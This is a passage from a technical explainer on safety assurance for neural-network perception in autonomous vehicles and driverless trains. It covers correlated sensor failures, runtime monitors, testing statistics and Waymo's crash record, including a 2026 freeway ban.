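$$r = \frac{P(\text{both miss}) - p^2}{p(1-p)} \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.3$, the probability that both channels miss is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037. The second channel then removes 63 percent of the first channel's misses, instead of the 90 percent it would remove if it were independent.

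The price is more false alarms, because either channel can now make the car brake for nothing. Suppose each channel raises a false alarm on 1 in 100 stretches of empty road, and these alarms are independent:

| Rule | Misses, $r = 0$ | Misses, $r = 0.3$ | Misses, $r = 1$ | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 1 in 100 |
| Brake if either channel reports a person | 1 percent | 3.7 percent | 10 percent | about 2 in 100 |
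| Brake only if both do | 19 percent | 16.3 percent | 10 percent | 1 in 10,000 |

Requiring both channels to report a person before the system brakes nearly eliminates false alarms, but the pair then misses more people than one channel would alone. A designer could compromise by braking gently when only one channel reports a person and hard when both do.

These rules combine finished detections, an approach called *late fusion*. In *early fusion*, a single network receives the raw data from all the sensors. It may find a pedestrian whose trace in each sensor's data is too faint for a separate detector to pick up. But the sensors no longer form separate channels, so there are no independent detections to check the network's output against.

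### How channels come to fail together

Two channels can fail together without sharing any parts. Give each channel the invented miss rates of the runway example: 5 percent in good conditions and 55 percent in the tenth of encounters with bad ones. Even if the misses are independent in any given conditions, both channels miss in

$$0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.55^2 = 0.0325$$

or 3.25 percent of encounters, a correlation of 0.25.

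Combining different kinds of sensor helps because different conditions impair them. Darkness might impair the camera and something else the lidar. If those two conditions never occur together, the same individual miss rates result in both sensors missing in only 0.75 percent of encounters, slightly less often than if their misses were independent. But some conditions impair both sensors, such as a parked van blocking the view of a child.

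Measurements of software and neural networks give little reason to assume that redundant components fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from one specification and ran each on a million tests. The programs were very reliable, but several of them failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that image-classifying networks with different designs also tended to get the same images wrong. Vassilev and colleagues' five detectors all missed the same half-hidden stop sign.

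None of these results gives a correlation for a camera and a lidar that are both used to detect pedestrians. To measure that correlation, testers would have to run both channels through many encounters and establish, independently of both, which pedestrians were present.

Adding more sensors doesn't prevent misses that all the sensors share. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) calculate that if five independent sensors each have a recall of 0.9, a majority vote has a recall of 0.991. But suppose half of each sensor's misses have a cause that makes all five fail, such as an object missing from all their training data. The vote's recall is then only about 0.95, and adding more sensors of this kind could not raise it above 0.95.

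Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this and ask for evidence that sensor failures are independent, or at least for a limit on how dependent they are. They are less worried about rain than about unfamiliar objects, because they expect rain to cause different errors in different sensors, which makes the errors noticeable. That is plausible for errors in an object's position, but less so for misses. If two sensors both miss a pedestrian in the rain, their outputs match, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

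### A guard around the detector

The Adelard templates also describe a simpler kind of protection. A learned sensor works alongside a *guard*, which checks whether the system is still inside a region where the sensor can be trusted. If it isn't, a recovery function takes over. One sample claim is that a GPS guard cuts false detections of traffic lights by 80 percent. Such a guard could reject any detection in a place where the map shows no traffic light, but it would also reject correct detections of temporary lights at roadworks.

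Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish three types of guard:

| Guard | What it watches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The conditions around the system | A photocell detects that the light is too poor for a drone |
| Health | The state of the learned model | A program alters the image slightly and checks whether the answer changes |
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs | A rule lowers the maximum speed in bad weather |

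The example in the templates uses guards without machine learning, because a guard needs more assurance than the sensor it protects and engineers know how to provide that for conventional software. Avoiding machine learning is easy when the guard is a photocell, but hard when it must detect subtle changes in the surroundings. For those changes, the templates discuss confidence measures that a network itself has to learn.

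A safety case that relies on a guard needs evidence that the trusted region is safe, large enough to be useful, and simpler to describe than the model. It also needs evidence that the guard detects in time when the system leaves that region, and that the recovery function works. Design documents and bench tests can provide much of this evidence for obvious changes such as darkness. For subtle changes, developers also need trials and simulations, probably with more varied data than they used to validate the model.

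The templates list doubts that the evidence must address. The guard may be too slow, or it may intervene so often that it creates new dangers. It may also share a weakness with the sensor, such as relying on the same data stream or performing poorly in the same situations. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that a wrong output can fall within the permitted range. This matters greatly for missed pedestrians, because an empty road is a normal output.

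### Six channels on a driverless freight train

Redundancy can give a system built from mediocre detectors a very high calculated level of safety. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, studied a freight train with no staff on board. Their basic module has two camera channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. Each has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. A *voter* compares the results and reports an obstacle if either channel does. It also reports a fault if the channels disagree for long.

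The fault tree starts from the hazard that the module reports a clear track when an obstacle is present, and it has two main branches. In one, the channels disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement. In the other, both channels fail at once because of their cameras, image processing or communication links. The team assumes developers have built everything except perception to the strictest integrity level, so the tree leaves out design errors in the other parts. Hardware faults then contribute so little that the result is almost exactly the product of the two channels' miss rates.

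With a miss rate of 4 percent per channel, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16 percent, of obstacles. The team assumes that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice in 24 hours, which gives one module

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-4} \text{ hazardous failures per hour}$$

(The paper prints about half this figure. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) give the correct one in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a longer report from the same University of Bremen project.) The limit is one failure in 10 million hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour, so a single module fails about 1,300 times as often as allowed.

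The team therefore uses three modules and stops the train unless all three agree that the track is clear. A hazardous failure now requires all six channels to miss the obstacle:

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

This is almost 300 times better than the limit. Six channels that each miss 10 percent of obstacles would just meet the limit by the same multiplication. If every step is sound, a detector that misses one obstacle in ten can be part of an acceptably safe system.

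The multiplication depends on independence, which the team assumes and proposes to test later. The first three rows below apply the team's formula, and the last adds a common cause. Only the first row is in the paper:

| Assumption | Hazardous failures per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent channels that each miss 4 percent | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.003 times |
| Six independent channels that each miss 10 percent | $8.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.8 times |
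| 4 percent each, correlation of 0.3 within each module | $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.9 times |
| 4 percent each, but no channel recognises 1 obstacle in 1,000 | $8.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | about 830 times |

To stay within the limit, all six channels could miss together on only about one in 800,000 obstacles. That is hard to achieve when all six use cameras.

Gleirscher and colleagues address one common cause of failure, bad weather, by detecting it from the camera images. In thick fog, successive images look identical and contain no shapes, and a snowstorm looks like random noise. The researchers expect at least one channel to detect such conditions, after which the train makes an emergency stop. This may work for fog that hides everything, but it could miss a light fog that hides only a distant person, because the image would still contain plenty of shapes.

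For the remaining causes, they propose to find the pixels that led each channel to its answer and run a statistical test of whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network. This test probably doesn't measure the right thing. Two good channels that both find a car on the track should both rely on the pixels that show the car, so the test could reject them even though both are correct. Channels that use different pixels could also both miss a person in dark clothing in a tunnel. A direct test would compare which obstacles each channel misses.

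The miss rates are also provisional. The project proposes to estimate them by sorting images that the network treats alike into classes, then sampling until it is unlikely that a class has been overlooked. So far it has tried the sorting step on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, because there is no public collection of railway obstacle images.

Gleirscher and colleagues consider the rate acceptable only for freight trains at up to 120 km/h, because they found no reliable figures for camera-based detection at higher speeds. They justify the limit of one failure in 10 million hours by arguing that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train. Peleska and colleagues exclude trains carrying dangerous goods, which need a driver in control or at least supervising. In a separate analysis without failure rates, they judge that driverless metro trains could also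 be certified, but high-speed trains could not. The signalling system keeps other trains out of the way, so the detector only has to find people, vehicles and objects that should not be on the track.

European railway standards would not accept the calculation on its own. Both publications note that these standards let engineers claim a benefit from redundancy only against random hardware faults, not against gaps in what a network has learned. To address those gaps, the team relies on UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

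Stopping whenever one module disagrees will also cause unnecessary stops fairly often. Peleska and colleagues suggest that, with better channels, two votes out of three could be enough to declare the track clear. By the same formula, each channel's miss rate would have to fall from 4 percent to about 2.5 percent.

### Confidence scores

Other monitors try to judge when the detector should not be trusted. The cheapest evidence is the score that the detector attaches to each box. A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right:

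$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

If a detector's scores are well calibrated, about 900 out of 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Neural networks often fall short of this, and their scores tend to be too high. As Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, the usual last step of a classifier makes the scores add up to 1 but doesn't turn them into meaningful probabilities.

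Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed a simple correction in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). *Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw scores $z_i$ by a number $T$ before converting them:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose $T$ on labelled images kept out of training. A value above 1 makes the network less confident without changing which label it ranks first. The correction worked well on images like those used to choose $T$. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues later found, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), that such corrections fall short when the images change, for instance through blur or noise, which is when a vehicle most needs a reliable score.

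Calibration also describes averages, so a detector can give a half-hidden pedestrian a score of 0.01 and still be calibrated, as long as 1 in 100 boxes with that score contains a person. Calibrated scores help a designer choose a threshold, but a monitor that checks only reported boxes can't detect a pedestrian for whom the detector reported no box.

Researchers usually test score-based monitors on image classifiers, by mixing familiar images with altered ones or with images of things absent from the classifier's training data. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that these monitors show promise at detecting the altered or new images but are worse at detecting the classifier's actual mistakes.

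A more computationally demanding option is to run the network several times with random parts switched off, or to run several networks, and measure how much the outputs vary. Wide variation suggests that the prediction is uncertain. The extra runs take time and computing power that a vehicle may not have, and networks with the same weakness can all give the same wrong answer.

### Unfamiliar inputs

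A second group of monitors ignores the detector's answer and checks whether the image resembles the training data. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. In one common method, developers train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild ordinary street scenes well, so a large difference between the original $x$ and the rebuilt image $\hat{x}$ suggests something unusual. The monitor raises an alarm if

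$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a limit that developers set in advance.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to illustrate three problems. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within that domain but has too few examples in the training data. The network may also fail to learn a sign that was in the data because of how the developers set up the training. An autoencoder has a fair chance of detecting the Chinese sign. It is least likely to detect the sign that the network failed to learn, because similar images were in the training data.

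The same problem limits how well these monitors can protect pedestrians. They may well detect heavy rain or a dirty lens, but a child's head above the bonnet of a parked car on a sunny day changes only a few pixels of an ordinary street scene. As Ferreira and colleagues note, two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so an autoencoder can accept an image on which the detector fails.

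Tests of these monitors often use merged image collections, artificial noise, or driving simulators with changing weather. Ferreira and colleagues report that results conflict and that several methods did poorly in their own retests. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five score-based methods in which none was best on every dataset and model, but the simplest, which uses only the network's highest score, did best overall.

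Part of the difficulty is defining success for a monitor. Many studies credit a monitor for rejecting every unusual image, including those the detector handles correctly. Ferreira and colleagues argue that testers should credit it for catching the detector's mistakes, on both familiar and unusual images. Hodge and colleagues want developers to set measurable targets, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

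A runtime monitor on a vehicle needs a much lower false alarm rate than is usual in research. A common benchmark measures how many bad inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95 percent of good ones. At ten images a second, a monitor that rejects the other 5 percent raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. The system could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but the vehicle would keep moving during the delay.

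### Consistency over time and between sensors

Consistency checks detect outputs that are physically implausible. Pedestrians don't vanish for a tenth of a second and come back, so a monitor can raise an alarm when a bounding box flickers. Other checks learn how labels normally change from one image to the next and how large boxes usually are in each part of the image. Monitors can also compare sensors. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that checks a camera's picture of the scene against lidar points, and another that treats a disagreement between two cameras as a sign that the detector has missed something.

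The Tempe crash shows what such a check might achieve. By 4.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software had already changed its classification of Herzberg twice. A monitor set to raise an alarm at the second change would have done so when the car was about 80 metres from her, almost twice the distance it needed to stop. But nobody knows how many false alarms the same rule would have raised in ordinary driving.

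Researchers have tested some of these checks by adding artificial disturbances to real driving recordings. The checks suit object detection well, but they do not catch a detector that misses a pedestrian in every image, because its output is consistent over time. They can easily catch one that finds the pedestrian in only half of the images, but those misses matter less because a tracker can already bridge many of the short gaps. A second sensor can reveal the persistent miss if it detects the pedestrian.

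### Acting on the worst plausible case

Instead of raising an alarm, a monitor can correct what the planner receives. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, did this for a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle, using cameras and two neural networks. For each reading $y$, such as a distance to the vehicle ahead, their method works out a set $M^{-1}(y)$ of true situations that could have produced it. The car then acts as if it were in the riskiest of them:

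$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x \,\in\, M^{-1}(y)\,\cap\,R} J(x)$$

Here $J(x)$ measures how close situation $x$ is to a collision or to leaving the lane, and $R$ is the set of situations from which the controller can keep the car safe. For example, if the networks estimate a gap of 30 metres and the set of possible gaps runs from 22 to 34 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 22 metres.

Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if the set always contains the true situation, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and any action that is safe in a riskier situation is also safe in a less risky one. They did not prove that the first condition holds. A separate network learned the sets from about 5,000 examples, collected in three hours of simulated driving, and on new data the sets contained the true situation 91.2 percent of the time.

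The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, three steering controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them chosen to be extreme. Without correction, the car was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. With correction, it was also safe in 33 of the other 45, and those trips took on average 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues trace the 12 remaining failures to moments when the set did not contain the true value. The correction's success also seems to have depended on the controller. With one of the three controllers, it made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe, but with another it made only six safe.

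This approach suits measurement errors, such as a distance that is off by a few metres. The tests covered following a known vehicle but not detecting an unexpected pedestrian. To account for missed pedestrians, the set would have to include the possibility that someone is there even when the detector reports nothing, and a car that always acted on that possibility would hardly move.

### A safe response in time

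A monitor can miss problems too, and an alarm is useful only if the vehicle can still do something about it. If a detector misses a share $m$ of encounters, the monitor notices a share $c$ of those misses, and the response prevents harm in a share $a$ of the cases that the monitor notices, then the share left unprotected is

$$m\,(1 - c\,a)$$

With $m = 0.1$, $c = 0.8$ and $a = 0.75$, it falls from 10 to 4 percent. The value of $c$ has to be estimated from encounters that the detector missed. A monitor that flags 95 percent of foggy images may flag far fewer of the misses, because many of them happen in clear weather.

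The right response depends on the vehicle. A train can usually stop safely, because the signals keep other trains away. In the design that Peleska and colleagues describe, the train first slows down for a distant obstacle in case the track clears, stops if it doesn't, and uses the emergency brakes only if the obstacle is close. But a train at 120 km/h that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs about 1.1 km to stop. The Bremen hazard rate counts only failures to report an obstacle, so it leaves out collisions in which the system reports the obstacle too late.

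Cars have fewer good options. Ferreira and colleagues find that most designs either return control to a human driver or brake hard. Handing over control is dangerous when the driver has little time to react, and an emergency stop on a highway may itself cause a crash. Switching to a simpler controller may not help if it needs the same perception that has just failed. This problem is acute for drones, which must find a place without people to make an emergency landing.

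A late response can still reduce the harm. On wet asphalt, a car at 30 mph needs about 51 metres to stop. If a monitor raises the alarm 40 metres from a pedestrian, the car will still hit them, but at about 16 mph instead of 30. If the monitor had detected the rain a minute earlier and slowed the car to 20 mph, the car would have stopped in time.

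## What testing and road experience can show

A test without a single miss doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. Suppose a system misses each encounter with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the miss rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

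$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If a system misses nothing in $n$ independent encounters, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below about $3/n$. Each miss that does occur raises the number of encounters they need:

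| Target miss rate | Encounters with no miss | With one miss | With three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 9,500 | 15,500 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 24,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 in a billion | 600 million | 950 million | 1.55 billion |

The first target is the limit from the 2022 motorway model, the second is the objective for the taxiing aircraft, and the third is close to Lala's limit for hard conditions. At 197 hazards an hour, a car would meet 6,000 hazards in about 30 hours on the motorway. At 100 critical decisions an hour, one car would need 6 million hours, or nearly 700 years, to make 600 million of them.

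A system must also be much better than the target to be likely to pass such a test. A system exactly at the target, with 5 misses per 10,000 encounters, has a 5 percent chance of completing 6,000 encounters without a miss. The chance rises to 22 percent if the miss rate is half the target and 74 percent if it is a tenth.

### Why a looser target can need more samples

Pai asks for at least 26,393 independent samples to check a miss rate of one image in ten, which is 200 times looser than 5 in 10,000. The number is larger because the task is different. A detector that may miss 10 percent of images can't pass a test that allows no misses, so testers have to measure its miss rate and show that the measurement is close to the truth. Pai uses a general result called Hoeffding's inequality:

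$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable error in the measured rate and $\delta$ is the probability of a larger error. The aircraft system stops meeting its objective at a miss rate of about 0.124 per image. Pai sets $\delta$ to 0.001 and $\epsilon$ to 0.012, which is half the distance between that limit and the required rate of 0.1.

The inequality holds however the errors are distributed, so Pai calls the result pessimistic and suggests the normal approximation as an alternative. That would require about 6,800 samples (a calculation not in the paper). The acceptable error matters most, since halving it quadruples the number of samples. Testers would need 380 million signs to measure the rate of missed signs to within 1 in 10,000 using Hoeffding's inequality. Under the rule of three, they would need 15,000 signs without a miss to support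 the same objective of 2 in 10,000.

An hour of video at ten images a second contains 36,000 images but far fewer than 26,393 independent samples, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and tend to repeat the same success or failure.

Statisticians have a rough correction for samples that come in groups. If each sign appears in $k$ images and the correlation between the results for those images is $r$, then $N$ images are worth about

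$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With 12 images per sign and the correlation of 0.25 from the invented runway example, each sign is worth 3.2 independent images. Testers would then need about 99,000 images of 8,250 signs. If all 12 images always shared one fate, they would need 26,393 signs, and at Pai's average of two signs per flight that means more than 13,000 flights. Even separate signs are not fully independent if the aircraft passes them on the same sunny morning with the same dirty lens.

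### Datasets, simulators and roads

Running a detector on a dataset of labelled recordings is the cheapest way to measure its performance. Developers can test every new version on the same images, and the labels show what the detector should have found. But most datasets contain too few examples of the encounters that matter. The street images in Li and colleagues' study contained 591 labelled children. Even if a detector found all of them, the result would support only the claim that it misses fewer than about 1 child in 200, and that claim assumes the labels are independent samples.

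A recorded dataset also can't show whether a late detection would end in a collision, because the images don't change in response to the planner. If the planner brakes, the next image still shows the view from a car that didn't. And if developers keep adjusting a network until it does well on one set of test images, its score on that set will overstate how well it does on new ones.

Simulation can show what happens next. Some simulators render the scene and feed the images to the real detector, as Vassilev and colleagues did with the half-hidden stop sign. Engineers can then stage thousands of dangerous encounters without endangering anybody, but the results carry over only if the detector responds to rendered images as it does to real ones.

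Other simulators leave out the images altogether. They know where every object is, and a *perception error model* decides which objects the planner gets to know about. Piazzoni and colleagues tested the Apollo driving system in this way. A very simple model needs only two numbers, the probability $a$ of a miss after a miss and the probability $b$ of a miss after a detection. Over a long run, these determine

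$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{b}{1-a+b} \qquad\qquad \text{average gap} = \frac{1}{1-a}\ \text{images}$$

Let $a$ be the probability that the model misses an object in an image after missing it in the previous one, and $b$ the probability that it misses the object after detecting it in the previous one. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1, the model misses the object in 10 percent of images, in gaps that average 1.1 images. If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.011, it still misses the object in about 10 percent of images, but the average gap lasts ten images, or one second at ten images per second. Engineers estimate $a$ and $b$ from real recordings, and a better model has separate values for different distances, light conditions and partly hidden objects.

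A million simulated runs with such a model show how often a miss of a given duration leads to a crash, which is the probability $q$ that Popov and colleagues had to assume. How often the real detector misses a pedestrian has to be measured separately, because engineers supplied the miss rate used in the simulation. The estimate of $q$ also depends on the accuracy of the error model. If the model treats camera and lidar failures as independent when a parked van blocks both sensors, the simulated car will look too safe.

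Driving on real roads tests the whole vehicle, with real sensors, in the mix of situations it will meet. But harm is rare, and misses are hard to count because a car that never noticed a pedestrian doesn't record the miss. Somebody has to find it afterwards, perhaps by running a slower and better detector over the recording, and a pedestrian whom both detectors miss is not counted.

Each kind of evidence therefore suits a different factor in the accident rate $r \times m \times q$. Road driving gives the number of encounters, recordings give the miss rate in each condition, and simulation gives the chance that a miss ends in harm. The actual crash record is then a check on the calculated rate.

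### Covering situations and weighting them

*Situation coverage* is the share of a list of situations that testers have tried at least once. Covering every combination of Vassilev and colleagues' first settings for weather, sun and obstruction took 972 scenarios. Adding three kinds of pedestrian would triple that number. Testers often settle for covering every pair of settings, which would take only 18 well-chosen scenarios. Those 18 could easily leave out a sign behind an ambulance on a rainy night, because that situation combines three settings.

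Coverage is useful for finding gaps. From an empty table row for wheelchair users, the test team can see what to film next, which they could not learn from a recall figure. But coverage does not measure the failure rate. After a single success in some situation, the failure rate there could still be as high as 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 5 percent, testers need 59 successes in a row in each situation, or about 57,000 runs for 972 situations. Coverage also cannot reveal a situation that nobody put on the list.

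Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will happen in use. For the second purpose, testers need an *operational profile*, a description of how often each kind of input occurs once the system is at work. With $w_i$ as the share of encounters in situation $i$ and $p_i$ as the miss rate there, the rate in use is

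$$p_{\text{use}} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

The weights let testers concentrate on hard situations and correct for it later. In the runway example, the system misses about 53 percent of signs in bad conditions and almost none in good ones. If half the test encounters took place in bad conditions, the raw miss rate would be about 27 percent. Only a tenth of real encounters take place in bad conditions, so weighting brings the miss rate down to the correct 5.3 percent. If the aircraft moves to an airport where a fifth of encounters have low sun, the weighted miss rate doubles.

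Dong and colleagues estimate the "probability of misclassification per random input", where "random" means drawn from the operational profile. They also account for how well the network handles small changes around each tested input because, they argue, nobody should trust a reliability figure for a network that slight changes can fool. Their measure is a rate per input, so an engineer who applies it to video still has to relate it to encounters.

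### Starting with evidence

The rule of three treats the system as a complete unknown. Engineers usually have other evidence by the time they start the final test, such as results for an earlier version or for each sensor. Bayesian statistics offers a way to count it. Let $d$ be the probability, before the test, that the system is unsound and misses encounters at rate $p$. Assume that a sound system never misses, which is generous. After $n$ encounters without a miss, the remaining doubt is

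$$\frac{d\,(1-p)^n}{(1-d) + d\,(1-p)^n}$$

If $p$ is 5 in 10,000, an engineer who starts with 50 percent doubt needs about 5,900 encounters to reduce it to 5 percent, almost the same as under the rule of three. An engineer who starts with 10 percent doubt needs only about 1,500, and one who starts with 4 percent needs none. The method therefore saves testing only to the extent that someone can defend the starting figure.

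Dong and colleagues acknowledge this. Some of them had earlier worked out how to combine prior knowledge of a self-driving car's components with its road record, but had not discussed where that knowledge would come from. Their later paper tries to get it from the operational profile and robustness tests. This is reasonable for errors that such tests can expose, but it offers little protection against a blind spot that the earlier evidence shares, such as a kind of pedestrian missing from the training data, the test data and the operational profile.

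### 271 million driverless miles

A crash record bypasses most of these difficulties because it counts what happens after the detector, the tracker, the other sensors and the planner have all done their work. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes such a record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places (the counts in the first three rows follow from the published reductions):

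| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82 percent |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95 percent |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93 percent |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86 percent |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48 percent |

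Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. The Waymo crashes come from reports the company must file with NHTSA, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then weights these figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes.

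NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The airbag figures show an 82 percent reduction without any such correction, which suggests that the result doesn't come from the correction.

The percentages also depend on how often human drivers crash in each city. Waymo reports a reduction in injury crashes of 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 crashes per million miles, but the rates for human drivers are 6.71 and 2.49.

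The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or tired and people in old cars. An insurance study by Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, partly accounts for the age of the cars. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. Nobody has made the same comparison for sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day.

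The best independent check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 of those crashes for driverless Waymos, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. Chance variation in the count of 64 alone means the 68 percent figure could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 percent.

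The results vary by city. Crashes were 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin they were 4 percent higher, on a small sample. In Waymo's own analysis, San Francisco had the largest reduction in injury crashes. The two analyses count different crashes over different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but their different results for San Francisco are a reason not to rely on any single city's figure. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, and without it nobody can calculate their crash rates.

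This record makes it far more likely that dangerous encounters are common and the cars come through nearly all of them safely than that one in ten ends in harm. If one in ten did, 183 injury crashes would mean only about 1,830 dangerous encounters in 271 million miles, or one every 148,000 miles. Human drivers in the same places have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, so they would have to fail in more than half of such encounters. The record can't be used to separate the detector's contribution from that of cautious driving or overlapping sensors, but judging the vehicle as a whole doesn't require that breakdown.

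### Closed freeway lanes

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's autonomous cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, on 5 November according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another seemed to try to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The order took effect on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

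Similar incidents had happened in the spring, and the recall report that Waymo filed about them, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), is the best evidence on whether perception was at fault:

| Date | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix | The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | The software put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognise the zone, or both |
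| 5 November | Three cars entered a closure near Burlingame | Not publicly established |

Perception in the broad sense was at fault in April, but the detector may still have found a sign, since a car can detect a sign without working out that the ramp is closed. For May, Waymo's wording leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the zone or recognised it and made a bad choice. For November, the department's stated reasons concern where the cars went, not why. Waymo's own description, as summarised in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, refers only to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. The ban therefore doesn't prove that the cars missed a detection.

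Other recalls show that a car can detect something and still behave dangerously, in encounters that a detection rate would count as successes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slowed when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road, but might not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing.

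The ban doesn't refute the crash record. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. It also counts only crashes, and Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury in connection with the closed lanes. A regulator who relied on the injury rate would therefore have acted only after a car had hit someone, such as a road worker.

The May incident also shows why encounters in a fleet are not independent. Seven cars made the same kind of error on the same day, presumably because they ran the same software and encountered similar cones. Counting these as seven independent failures would overstate the failure rate for freeway driving in general. A thousand successful trips past one well-marked closure would be weak evidence that the cars could handle the next one.

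### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so US road deaths in 2023 came to roughly one every 78 million miles. At that rate, about three or four people would die in 271 million miles. A company would need about 235 million miles without a death, or 370 million with one, to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are less deadly than that. It would need almost 1.2 billion miles without a death to show that they are 80 percent less deadly. These figures use the national average, and the rate on city streets may differ.

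The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes suggests, but doesn't prove, that deaths have fallen too. Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But a reconstruction of human crashes can't include the kinds that only a machine would cause, and crashes caused by driving at speed through a closed construction zone may well be among them.

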